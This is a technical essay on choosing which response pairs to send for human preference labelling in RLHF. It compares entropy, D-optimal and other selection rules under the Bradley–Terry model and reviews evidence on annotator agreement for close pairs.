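# Choosing near-tie response pairs for preference labelling when human labels are unreliable

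## Preference labels, reward gaps and the choice of which pairs to label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Each recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these labels. It can score any response, and it gives higher scores to responses that people would tend to prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores.

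RLHF relies on comparisons largely because they are easier to make than the alternatives. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one takes far less effort than writing a good one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey for statisticians also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that tone, politeness and safety are hard to capture in a single correct response. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking for later changes. The annotator preferred the second answer, and that label was presumably easy to give. Lambert reproduces a harder case, in which ChatGPT showed a user two responses so close in content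 that any choice between them would be noisy.

### Why labels are scarce and pairs are not

Annotators often rate a pair of responses on a scale, such as five points with a tie in the middle or eight points with no tie allowed. Developers commonly reduce this rating to a binary label before training. A slight preference and an overwhelming one then get the same label, which discards the annotator's judgement of how close the two responses were.

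Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. A fairly small contract with a labelling company costs around $500,000 and runs for six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches. AI labels have not made human labels redundant. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels, and the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

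Generating another response from the language model takes little computation, whereas each human label costs money. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) builds on this difference by generating many responses per prompt and paying for labels on only a few of the possible pairs. A prompt with d responses has d(d − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 4 responses give 6 pairs and 20 give 190. A developer with 10,000 prompts and 20 responses to each has 1.9 million candidate pairs. A budget of 50,000 labels covers less than 3% of them, so a person or a rule has to choose which pairs to label.

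### The linear Bradley–Terry model

Most selection rules start from a simple model of how labels depend on rewards. A language model converts a prompt and a response into a list of numbers called the feature vector (4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B, one of Meta's open models). A linear reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form the parameter vector θ, which is estimated from the labels.

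For a pair of responses to the same prompt, write z for the feature vector of the first minus that of the second. The difference between their rewards, the reward gap, is then

Δ = θᵀz,

which is positive when the first response has the higher reward. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, supplies the link to the label. The label y equals 1 (first response preferred) with probability

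σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli draw: one toss of a coin whose chance of heads is σ(Δ).

| Reward gap Δ | Probability of preferring the first response | Labels in 100 that go to the other response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 5 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, about a quarter of the labels favour the lower-reward response when the reward gap is 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the model as an account of how a noisy or unreliable labeller produces answers, so the model already includes this randomness. Misclicks and labels recorded under the wrong response would add noise beyond that.

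The model determines only differences in reward, because adding the same constant to both rewards leaves Δ, and therefore every label probability, unchanged. The unit of reward is defined only relative to the noise, so a gap of 1 is the gap at which 73% of labels favour the higher-reward response. This relies on the strong assumption that one noise scale (the number that divides the gap before it enters σ) applies to all pairs. A common extension that Liu and colleagues describe lets the noise vary between annotators by replacing σ(Δ) with σ(βΔ), where β is large for a careful annotator and small for a careless one. However, each annotator's β usually stays the same from one pair to the next.

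A near-tie pair, or close pair, is one whose reward gap is small compared with this noise. At Δ = 0.2, the model predicts a split of 55 to 45. The logistic shape of σ is a convention, and Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, list a straight line and the cumulative normal curve as other options. The general name for such a function is the choice curve.

### Fitting the weights

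Maximum likelihood chooses the θ under which the labels that came in would have been most probable. With n labelled pairs, this means maximising

Σᵢ [ yᵢ log σ(θᵀzᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(θᵀzᵢ)) ],

which is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as the inputs. If 100 people compare one and the same pair and 73 prefer the first response, the best-fitting gap is log(73/27), or 0.99. Real datasets rarely have 100 labels on a pair, and they can do without them because all pairs share the same θ: a label on one pair shifts the estimated gap on every other pair that differs in some of the same features. Developers usually train the whole network on this objective, features included. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, carry the linear theory over to such networks by applying it to the last layer alone.

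How far off is the resulting estimate likely to be? The standard tool is the Fisher information matrix, which for this model is

I(θ) = Σᵢ σ′(Δᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ, with σ′(Δ) = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)).

Each labelled pair adds one term, the matrix zzᵀ multiplied by the weight σ′(Δ). The matrix encodes which features the two responses differ in, and by how much. The weight is the slope of the choice curve at the reward gap Δ, which is how fast the probability of preference changes as the gap changes. It also equals the variance of the label.

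With many labels, the inverse of this matrix approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, so a larger information matrix means smaller errors. For a pair with feature difference z, the approximate variance of the estimated gap is zᵀI(θ)⁻¹z, and its square root is the standard error. In the earlier example of 100 labels on a single pair with a true gap of 1, each label contributes 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197, so the total information about the gap is 19.7 and the standard error is 1/√19.7, or about 0.23. Halving that error takes 400 labels. Errors are larger for combinations of features that the labelled pairs barely cover. If no labelled pair differs in some feature, the matrix has no inverse and the labels cannot determine that feature's weight.

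These numbers hold only for large samples, and only if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The weights also depend on the true reward gaps, which are unknown, so in practice practitioners use current estimates instead. For deep reward models the formula is a local approximation, and Liu and colleagues note that its quality has not been fully studied.

### Designs and what they optimise

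A design is a rule or set of proportions that determines how many labels each candidate pair receives. Han and colleagues define it as a probability distribution over all pairs of responses to the same prompt. The developer draws n pairs from this distribution and has them labelled in one batch. Shen and colleagues work in rounds. In each round, they fit the reward model, score the unlabelled pairs and buy labels for the best-scoring ones. In both approaches, the information matrix depends on the pairs and the estimated weights but not on the labels, so a developer can compare designs before paying for new labels.

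To compare information matrices, we reduce each one to a single number, usually by one of two criteria. The D-criterion maximizes the determinant of the matrix, which minimizes the volume of the region where θ plausibly lies. The G-criterion minimizes the largest variance of any predicted reward gap among the candidate pairs.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates Kiefer and Wolfowitz's 1960 theorem that, for designs that leave out the weights σ′, a D-optimal design also minimises the largest prediction variance. With d features and n labels, that minimum is d/n times the noise variance, so with 4,096 features it takes many labels to make it small. For close pairs, the choice between these two criteria matters less than whether the formula includes the weights σ′. A design that includes them depends on estimated reward gaps as well as features, and gives priority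 to pairs with small gaps because the choice curve is steepest at zero.

Uncertainty sampling is a cruder approach that doesn't use the matrix. It selects the pairs whose outcome the current model predicts with the least certainty, which for a binary label means a predicted probability close to 0.5. Shen and colleagues illustrate the reason for avoiding lopsided pairs with a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

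### Two kinds of uncertainty

An outcome can be hard to predict because its probability is unknown or because it is random even when the probability is known, and these two situations call for different responses. Suppose someone tosses an unfamiliar coin ten times and gets five heads. The coin may be fair, but a 0.4 or 0.6 chance of heads would fit those tosses nearly as well. After 10,000 tosses, half of them heads, they know the chance of heads to within about one percentage point, but the next toss is still just as hard to predict.

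Uncertainty about the coin's bias is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more tosses. Once the bias is known, the remaining uncertainty about the next toss is aleatoric, because it comes from randomness in the outcome that more tosses can't remove. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also uses a coin to explain this distinction, and notes that the error in the estimated bias shrinks only with the square root of the number of tosses. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) borrows an example from weather forecasting to separate the two. A forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give 20% as a best guess based on little data.

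In preference learning, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about θ, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from the Bernoulli draw that produces the label. A predicted probability of 0.5 can come from either. Two paraphrases of the same answer, on a topic with thousands of labels, get 0.5 because their rewards are almost equal. Two responses on a topic with no labelled pairs may also get 0.5 because the model has no data on that topic, even though their true reward gap could be 3. Uncertainty sampling ranks these pairs equally, but the standard error of the estimated gap is small for the first pair and large for the second.

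Collecting more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a small construction. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and labels can come from two sources. Labels from the first are fair coin flips, independent of the bit, and labels from the second equal the bit. A million labels from the first source leave the uncertainty about the bit unchanged, while one label from the second removes it. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on where the labels come from, which is what we choose when we design the labelling.

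### The problem with close pairs

Zhao and Jun base their method on the intuition that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and therefore the informative ones to label. This reasoning is sound under the Bradley–Terry model. A single label on a close pair is almost pure chance, but the proportion of labels favouring the higher-reward response still rises with the reward gap, from 50% at Δ = 0 to 55% at Δ = 0.2, so enough labels will reveal the gap. However, the reasoning depends on annotators behaving as the model assumes. If annotators who cannot separate two responses just pick the longer one, or the one on the left, the proportion stops following the reward gap, and their labels start to resemble the coin flips in Young's first place.

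The same worry arises in active learning, which studies how to use a model's current state to choose examples for people to label. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) describes highly uncertain data points as desirable to label but typically noisier. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) tested this conflict directly in simulations on three small tabular datasets (tumour measurements, banknotes and telescope events). With clean labels, uncertainty sampling beat random selection on all three, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of balanced accuracy averaged over the labelling budget. Uy then corrupted the labels, either evenly or mostly on the difficult examples, at the same average rate. On the tumour data, concentrating the errors on difficult examples reduced the advantage more than spreading them evenly at six of the eight error rates, but it did not reliably do so on the other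 two datasets. The average advantage never turned negative, even with errors expected in 30% of labels.

Uy's simulation is fairly reassuring for uncertainty sampling, but less so for preference labelling. It kept the chance of a wrong label below 45% on every example, so even the labels on the hardest examples carried some information about the right answer. There is no such guarantee when a person compares two nearly identical responses. The pairs a reward model is least certain about may also be the ones where people's labels are least informative, and a selection rule that assumes Bradley–Terry noise cannot detect this.

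## Why selection rules favour pairs with nearly equal rewards

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label is hardest to predict when the two responses have equal rewards. Several common selection rules score a pair by some measure of this unpredictability. Some use this measure alone, and can use the labelling budget on pairs of responses that barely differ. Others multiply it by how much the responses differ in features the model has yet to learn about, so they select quite different pairs.

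### Scores that peak at a tie

Let θ̂ be the current estimate of the weights and p̂ = σ(θ̂ᵀz) the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first response. Entropy selection, in the form that Shen and colleagues test, gives each pair the score

−p̂ log p̂ − (1 − p̂) log(1 − p̂),

and buys labels for the highest scores. With base-2 logarithms, a fair coin scores 1 bit and a certain outcome scores 0. Smallest-gap selection skips the logarithms and takes the pairs with the smallest |θ̂ᵀz|, which is how Zhao and Jun define uncertainty sampling. Entropy falls steadily as the estimated gap grows in either direction, so the two scores always rank pairs in the same order. For binary labels they are the same rule.

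The D-criterion includes the same unpredictability through the weight p̂(1 − p̂). Shen and colleagues score a whole batch of pairs by the determinant

det Σᵢ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ.

The effect of a single pair is easier to see. Adding one pair to an existing information matrix I multiplies its determinant by

1 + p̂(1 − p̂) · zᵀI⁻¹z,

so the best next pair is the one with the largest product p̂(1 − p̂) · zᵀI⁻¹z. The first factor is the variance of the label, which is aleatoric. The second is the variance of the estimated gap, which is epistemic. Entropy selection has a counterpart to the first factor but none to the second.

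| Reward gap | Entropy of the label (bits) | Weight p(1 − p) | Weight as a share of its value at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.197 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.105 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.045 | 18% |

For two pairs with the same z, it would take between five and six labels at a gap of 3 to match one label at a tie. This comparison is hypothetical, because two pairs with the same z have the same gap. The top of the curve is fairly flat, however. At a gap of 0.5 the weight is still 0.235, or 94% of the maximum, so even under the Bradley–Terry model there is little to gain from preferring an exact tie to a close pair.

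Finding the batch with the largest determinant is infeasible for thousands of candidates. Shen and colleagues approximate the search by measuring how strongly the determinant of M, the information matrix of the whole pool, depends on each pair. The score is proportional to p̂(1 − p̂) · zᵀM⁻¹z, the same product as before. One drawback is that two pairs whose responses differ in the same way both score highly, although the second adds less once the first is labelled. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also uses the weighted matrix, but to choose the pair and the annotator together.

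Uncertainty sampling is the simpler option, and the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes it as commonly used. It is appealing partly because it needs only the predicted rewards, so it works with any network. The theoretical algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) selects a pair for labelling when the uncertainty about its reward gap, computed from the features, exceeds a threshold. That calculation assumes a linear reward, so the practical version uses the size of the predicted gap instead, and therefore selects pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards rather than pairs whose gap is uncertain.

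This practical version builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model and derives an implicit reward from the language model's own probabilities. Pairs with a predicted reward gap below 1.5, where the predicted chance that the first response is preferred is between 18% and 82%, get a label from the dataset. For the other pairs, training uses the model's own prediction as the label. (The printed formula reverses the inequality, but the text describes this version.) This version averaged 59.0 on six benchmarks with 32,000 queried labels, against 58.7 for ordinary DPO with 62,000. This is weak evidence that the selection improved the model, since it scored higher on three benchmarks and lower on the other three. Without TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, its average would have been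 lower than DPO's.

### Rules that ignore the gap or prefer a large one

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, leave the weight out and maximise the determinant of the average of zzᵀ. The weight depends on θ, which nobody knows before labelling starts, so they replace it with a lower bound that holds for every θ they allow. They can then compute the whole design in advance.

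Their assumptions limit the loss from ignoring the reward gap. Each response's feature vector and θ have length at most 1, so no gap can exceed 2 and the weight always lies between 0.105 and 0.25. They also tried a design that adapts to the labels and saw no benefit for pairs. In one experiment, they took 2,000 questions with two answers each from a dataset published by Anthropic and simulated the labels from a fitted choice model. Their design needed 300 labels to order the answers as accurately as random selection did with 1,000. A rule can therefore do well without using the gap, at least when the labels follow the assumed model. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* correctly notes that such a design is not guaranteed to be optimal, and the loss can be larger when some gaps are much wider than 2.

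A second approach selects the pair whose estimated gap has the widest confidence interval. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) score a pair by √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H is the information matrix of the earlier labels plus a small constant on the diagonal. H gives less weight to earlier pairs with lopsided rewards, so a feature that has appeared only in such pairs counts as poorly covered. The score does not depend on the candidate pair's own gap.

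Das and colleagues justify looking at coverage with a constructed case of N prompts, each with two responses. The responses differ only in the first feature on every prompt but one, where they differ mostly in the second. A developer who picks far fewer than N prompts at random will very likely miss that prompt, and the fitted model will then predict the wrong preference on it. All the pairs have the same true reward gap, so even knowing every gap exactly would not help the developer find the missed prompt.

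Zhao and Jun analyse another case, in which each of d pairs tests a different feature. The gap is 1 on every pair except the last, where it is close to zero. If pair i has tᵢ labels so far, the variance of its estimated gap is 1/(σ′(Δᵢ)tᵢ). The widest-interval rule evens out these variances. Each label on the close pair gives more information, so that pair ends up with fewer labels, about 79% as many as each of the others when its gap is almost zero. The D-criterion multiplies the variance by σ′(Δᵢ), which leaves 1/tᵢ, so every pair gets the same number of labels. Smallest-gap selection with accurate estimates puts every label on the close pair. The D-criterion therefore favours close pairs only when wider pairs test the same features.

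Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, instead choose the pairs with the largest predicted reward difference |r̂₁ − r̂₂|. They argue that if the model is confidently wrong about a pair, the label will produce a large correction. DPO multiplies each training step by the probability that the model gave to the opposite label. This multiplier is 0.5 at a predicted tie, whichever label comes in. At a predicted gap of 3, it is 0.95 if the label contradicts the model and 0.05 if it agrees.

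The average multiplier at a gap of 3 therefore exceeds 0.5 only if the model is wrong on more than half of such pairs. A model with accurate probabilities would be wrong on 5% of them, giving an average of 0.09. Muldrew and colleagues apply their argument to early training, when the model is often wrong, but it would have to be worse than chance for wide gaps to have the higher average multiplier. The average may understate their case because a few large corrections could matter a lot. Responses with very different predicted rewards may also differ more in content, which would enlarge the rest of the training step. They report win rates on average 1–6% higher with active selection, for models of about a billion parameters. GPT-4 supplied the labels and was over 90% consistent when it labelled 50 pairs twice, so we can infer little from this result about noisy human annotators.

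Later papers describe this method in conflicting ways. Shen and colleagues credit Muldrew and colleagues with entropy selection, but the original paper uses the entropy of the language model's completions, which is high when the model could answer a prompt in many different ways. That entropy is used to choose prompts, while label entropy is used to choose pairs. *CoAct* (2026) credits Muldrew and colleagues with a "preference certainty" baseline that picks the least certain pairs, but they picked the most certain ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) stays closer to the original, filtering first by the language model's uncertainty and then by reward margin. Anyone comparing "preference certainty" results across papers has to check whether each paper selected the most or the least certain pairs.

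### Near-duplicates and trade-offs

The gap θᵀz can be close to zero for two reasons. In a near-duplicate pair, z itself is small because the two responses hardly differ. An example is the ChatGPT pair in Lambert's textbook, where both responses have almost the same content. In a trade-off pair, z is large but its parts cancel when weighted by θ. For example, one response might be more accurate and the other easier to read, with the two advantages contributing equally to reward. Both kinds of pair have a predicted probability near 0.5, so entropy selection gives them similar scores.

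Labels on a near-duplicate pair carry much less information than labels on a trade-off pair. The total information in a label, summed over the features, is p(1 − p)‖z‖², where p is the probability that the annotator prefers the first response and ‖z‖ is the length of the feature difference z. A near-duplicate with length 0.1 contributes at most 0.0025. A trade-off with length 2 contributes about 1, or 400 times as much. Labels on the trade-off show how annotators weigh accuracy against readability, because a small change in those weights strongly affects the share of labels each response receives.

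Length here means distance in the reward model's feature space. Two responses may have almost the same features and still differ in a way that matters to people, such as a single wrong digit. The formula would then treat the pair as a near-duplicate, even though an annotator could easily choose between them.

Zhao and Jun built a synthetic test in which near-duplicates make uncertainty sampling perform poorly. It has 100 pairs described by 15 features. Sixty pairs have a z of length 1 and gaps between 0.61 and 1.00. The other 40 have a z of length 0.15 and gaps between about 0.045 and 0.09, and apart from a component along θ they all differ in the same direction. By the formula above, a label on one of the 60 carries at least 35 times as much information as a label on one of the 40. Yet uncertainty sampling concentrated on the 40, leaving most other directions with few labels. After 20,000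 labels, it had confidently identified the preferred response in far fewer pairs than the other methods had. Zhao and Jun arranged the pairs to cause this problem, so the test does not measure how often it occurs in real data. However, sampling many responses from one language model seems likely to produce plenty of near-duplicates.

### Ties and the scale of the rewards

Pairs with exactly equal rewards can show which features compensate for which, but not how large a reward difference is relative to the noise in people's choices. If θᵀz = 0, then doubling θ leaves the gap at zero and the predicted split at 50–50. So θ and 2θ fit a dataset made up entirely of exact ties equally well, however many labels it contains.

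One label contributes σ′(Δ)Δ² to the information about this overall scale. The quantity is zero at a tie and only 0.01 at a gap of 0.2. It rises to 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.42 at 2, then falls to 0.41 at 3 and 0.28 at 4. Setting the derivative to zero gives

2 + Δ(1 − 2σ(Δ)) = 0,

whose positive solution is Δ ≈ 2.4, where about 92% of labels favour the better response. On this measure, a pair that most people would find fairly easy is worth over 40 times as much as one with a gap of 0.2.

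The scale of the rewards affects fine-tuning, although it does not change which of two responses a reward model ranks higher. Fine-tuning usually balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the original language model, so doubling all rewards has the same effect on the result as halving that penalty.

The value of 2.4 also appears when an experimenter can choose how strongly two options differ, so that the direction of z is fixed but its length is not. Unless z is exactly at right angles to θ, the gap Δ grows in proportion to the length of z. ‖z‖² therefore grows with Δ², and the information is again proportional to Δ²σ′(Δ). Making the two responses more alike shortens z and raises the weight σ′(Δ). This increases the information only while the gap is above about 2.4, because below that the loss from shortening z outweighs the gain from the higher weight.

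*A note on locally optimal designs for generalized linear models* (2019) gives an exact example with two features and no constant term. The D-optimal design puts half of the observations at each of two points, (u, 0) and (0, u), where u solves 2 + u + 2eᵘ − ueᵘ = 0. This is the equation above in another form, so u is about 2.4. Long trade-offs are impossible here because the features cannot be negative and both weights are positive. The optimal design would include them if they were available.

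Developers choosing among existing responses cannot make z as large as they like, and pairs that differ more will often have larger reward gaps too. The best pairs may therefore lie between a tie and a clear win. This probably explains why *Active Reward Modeling*, the published version of Shen, Sun and Ton's (2025) paper, recommends "moderate reward differences" even though the weight in its formula peaks when the difference is zero.

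### Four pairs under each rule

A small example shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose there are two features, accuracy and readability, and the current estimate of their weights is θ̂ = (1, 1). Suppose also that the information matrix from earlier labels is the identity, so both weights are estimated with equal precision. The variance of an estimated gap is then ‖z‖².

| Pair | Feature difference z | Estimated gap | Entropy (bits) | Gap variance ‖z‖² | D-criterion score p̂(1 − p̂)‖z‖² |
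|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Trade-off | (1.6, −1.4) | 0.2 | 0.993 | 4.52 | 1.12 |
| Clear win | (1.2, 1.2) | 2.4 | 0.413 | 2.88 | 0.22 |
| Walkover | (2, 2) | 4.0 | 0.130 | 8.00 | 0.14 |

The rules rank the four pairs as follows, with the zzᵀ rule applied to one pair at a time:

| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
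| Entropy or smallest gap | Near-duplicate | Trade-off | Clear win | Walkover |
| D-criterion with weights | Trade-off | Clear win | Walkover | Near-duplicate |
| Widest interval, or zzᵀ alone | Walkover | Trade-off | Clear win | Near-duplicate |
| Largest predicted difference | Walkover | Clear win | Trade-off | Near-duplicate |

Entropy selection ranks the near-duplicate pair first, while every other rule ranks it last. The near-duplicate and trade-off pairs differ by only 0.005 bits in entropy, but by a factor of about 450 in D-criterion score.

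The D-criterion does not keep choosing close pairs either. If the estimates stay fixed and pairs can be labelled repeatedly, its first four labels go to the trade-off. Those labels measure accuracy relative to readability fairly well, so the fifth goes to the clear win, which provides information about the scale. Over a large budget, the D-optimal design splits the labels equally between the trade-off, with a gap of 0.2, and the clear win, with a gap of 2.4. Without the weights, the design gives half of the labels to the trade-off and half to the walkover, where under 2% of annotators would choose the worse response. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns about this loss. The clear win's feature difference is smaller than the walkover's and points in the same direction, but each label on the clear win provides over 50% more information than one on the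 walkover.

### Which pairs the rules draw in a simulated problem

Shen and colleagues plotted the comparisons that several selection rules chose in a problem with two-dimensional inputs. The true reward was the logarithm of a density with two narrow peaks, at (−2.5, −2.5) and (2.5, 2.5), each with variance 0.25. In each of four rounds, they sampled 1,000 points from a standard normal distribution, used a rule to choose 200 comparisons, and simulated the labels with the Bradley–Terry model. They trained a small neural network on these labels to estimate the reward.

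Entropy selection paired points of similar estimated reward, so its comparisons followed the contour lines of the reward function. The largest-difference rule compared a few extreme points with many others. This spread the labels over a wide range of rewards, but Shen and colleagues suggest it may have made each comparison less informative. Maximising the determinant without the weights produced varied comparisons, often between points with quite different rewards. The coreset method, which looks for a small subset that would train nearly the same model as the full data, did the same. BatchBALD, which selects by mutual information, also produced varied comparisons, but with no clear pattern.

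The weighted D-criterion instead used certain points as anchors and compared each with many others. Shen and colleagues interpret this as a balance between covering the space and keeping the comparisons informative. Anchors suit a model of reward differences because comparing many points with one common point also links them to each other.

Wide reward gaps are very common in this problem. The reward is about −25 at the origin and about −13.5 one unit closer to either peak, a gap of more than 11, which makes the Bradley–Terry label for such a pair practically certain. Random pairs would often waste labels here, which favours any rule that avoids lopsided comparisons. Responses sampled from one language model are likely to be much closer in reward, so seeking out small gaps would help less. The descriptions are also based on looking at plots, so they show what kind of pairs each rule draws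 but not how much better one set is than another.

### Estimated ties and true ties

All the gap-based rules use θ̂, because the true θ is unknown. Before the first label, a model might start from θ̂ = 0. Every pair is then an estimated tie with a predicted probability of 0.5, so entropy selection scores them all equally. The D-criterion can still rank them, because every weight is 0.25 and the score depends only on the features.

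Theory may favour pairs with a reward gap near zero, but finding them requires a fairly accurate reward model. Statisticians met a similar problem long before RLHF. The review *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* explains that for a logistic model, the theory gives the best value of the combined predictor, such as α + βx for a drug dose x, but the experimenter needs good guesses of α and β to turn that value into a dose.

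When a rule selects pairs whose estimated rewards are nearly equal, the share that are real near-ties rises as the error in the estimates falls. Suppose that true gaps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and that the estimate adds an independent normal error. Early on, when the error has a standard deviation of 2, about 48% of the pairs with an estimated gap of zero have a true gap larger than 1 in either direction. Once the error's standard deviation has fallen to 0.5, only about 4% do.

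A pair that the model wrongly scores as a tie can be an excellent one to label. If the true gap is 2, 88% of annotators will choose the better response, while the model predicts an even split. The task is fairly easy for the annotators, and their labels can correct a large error in the model. On a true tie, the labels match the predicted even split, and they improve the model only by measuring a small gap more precisely.

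The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because a true tie with an estimated gap of 3 ranks low under smallest-gap selection and may never reach an annotator. The DPO variant with the threshold of 1.5 even uses the model's mistaken preference as the training label. Muldrew and colleagues' rule would send this pair to an annotator. That is a good reason to check some confident predictions, but a weaker reason to use the whole labelling budget on them.

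Zhao and Jun's test on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses fits this pattern. They bought labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first but later became about as accurate as their own method, which subtracts the estimated gap from the width of its confidence interval. The D-criterion did well early and then improved little. Zhao and Jun attribute the difference to uncertainty sampling's use of the labels it collects. Their explanation is compatible with the selected pairs changing from estimated ties to true ties, but the test did not measure how many were true ties.

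If the explanation is right, the average label quality from an early pilot will overestimate the average in later rounds. In the normal example, true gaps of less than 1 make up 52% of the estimated ties at the start and 96% once the error has fallen to 0.5. Annotators would face more hard choices as the reward model improved, even if the prompts, instructions and selection rule stayed the same.

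## How reliable human labels are when two responses are close

The usual measure of label reliability is the agreement rate: how often two annotators, or one annotator asked twice, give the same label for a pair. Low agreement on close pairs does not by itself mean that the labels are bad, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts it. If two labels are independent draws with the same probability p of preferring the first response, they agree with probability

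p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

The subtracted term is twice the weight σ′(Δ) from the Fisher information. A design that selects pairs with large weights therefore selects the pairs on which people agree least, even if every annotator behaves exactly as the model assumes.

| Reward gap Δ | Labels for the higher-reward response | Predicted agreement between two labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
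| 0.2 | 55% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

Agreement is an imprecise measure very near a tie, because no realistic study could distinguish a rate of 50.5% from the 50% expected if annotators chose at random. An agreement rate measures how random the labels are, but not whether they still tend to favour the better response. That depends on the choice curve, which can't be measured without separate information about the rewards.

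### One person asked twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected judgments from 87 people on pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. In each pair, one answer drew on stored facts about the person and the other did not. Participants rated one answer as much better or slightly better, or the two as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their first ratings.

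The annotators preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 pairs (68.0%). They did so for 17 of the 29 pairs they had first marked "slightly better" (58.6%) and for 34 of the remaining 46, which they had first marked "much better" (73.9%). The 73.9% figure matches the paper's own table.

Slight and strong preferences differ in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to establish a difference. The 95% confidence intervals are about 41% to 75% for slight preferences and 60% to 84% for strong ones. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat 75 judgments from ten people as independent.

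Chance agreement in this test is also below 50%. A repeat counted as a match only if the person preferred the same response again, so changing to "about the same" counted as a mismatch. In the main dataset, 18% of judgments were ties. Someone answering at random with that share of ties would match a previous choice 41% of the time, so 58.6% may be further above chance than a comparison with 50% suggests.

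More surprisingly, even strong preferences changed. In 12 of 46 cases, people who had called one answer "much better" did not prefer it when asked again only three days later. Restricting a dataset to strong preferences would still leave many unstable labels.

A language model had screened each person's queries and kept the 15 pairs with the most substantial differences based on personal information, so these pairs were not near-duplicates either. A "slightly better" label here more likely marks a trade-off, perhaps between a personal answer and a more general one. We can therefore learn little from the retest about how reliably people label two paraphrases of the same answer.

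The researchers therefore dropped the slight preferences, which left 291 pairs for their reward model. The model predicted 72.8% of the choices, which they describe as approaching the repeat rate of 73.9%. However, a model can predict choices more accurately than people repeat them. If choices were split in the same proportion on every pair, a 73.9% repeat rate would imply that people chose the more popular response 85% of the time, so a model that always picked that response would be right 85% of the time. If the splits varied between pairs, the best possible accuracy would be between 74% and 85%.

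Experts judging by explicit criteria can be more consistent. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to compare pairs of paintings on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique, with ties allowed. Each specialist saw 30 pairs a second time, after at least ten other pairs. Agreement with their earlier answers ranged from 78.3% to 93.3%. The gap between showings could be short, so some experts may have remembered what they chose.

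### Two people judging the same pair

Early work on training models to summarise provides evidence that agreement falls as quality differences shrink. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reviews the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries that the same trained model had generated with a lot of randomness. Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of these, and on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, which were between a baseline model's summary and one written by a person.

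These hard comparisons were probably not near-ties on average. If all the pairs in a group had the same reward gap and all the researchers shared the same rewards, 65% agreement would correspond to a gap of about 1.2, and 80% to about 2.1. Some of the hard pairs may have been much closer than that, but we can't identify them from the average.

Identifying an individual near-tie takes many labels. Gooding and Mansoor reproduce one pair, two summaries of a question about a road trip across the US, that got 11 votes each, and another where the vote was 22 to 0. Even for the evenly split pair, the 95% interval for the true share of raters who prefer one summary is about 31% to 69%, which allows a reward gap of up to 0.8 in either direction. Most preference datasets have between one and five labels per pair, far too few to identify which pairs are close.

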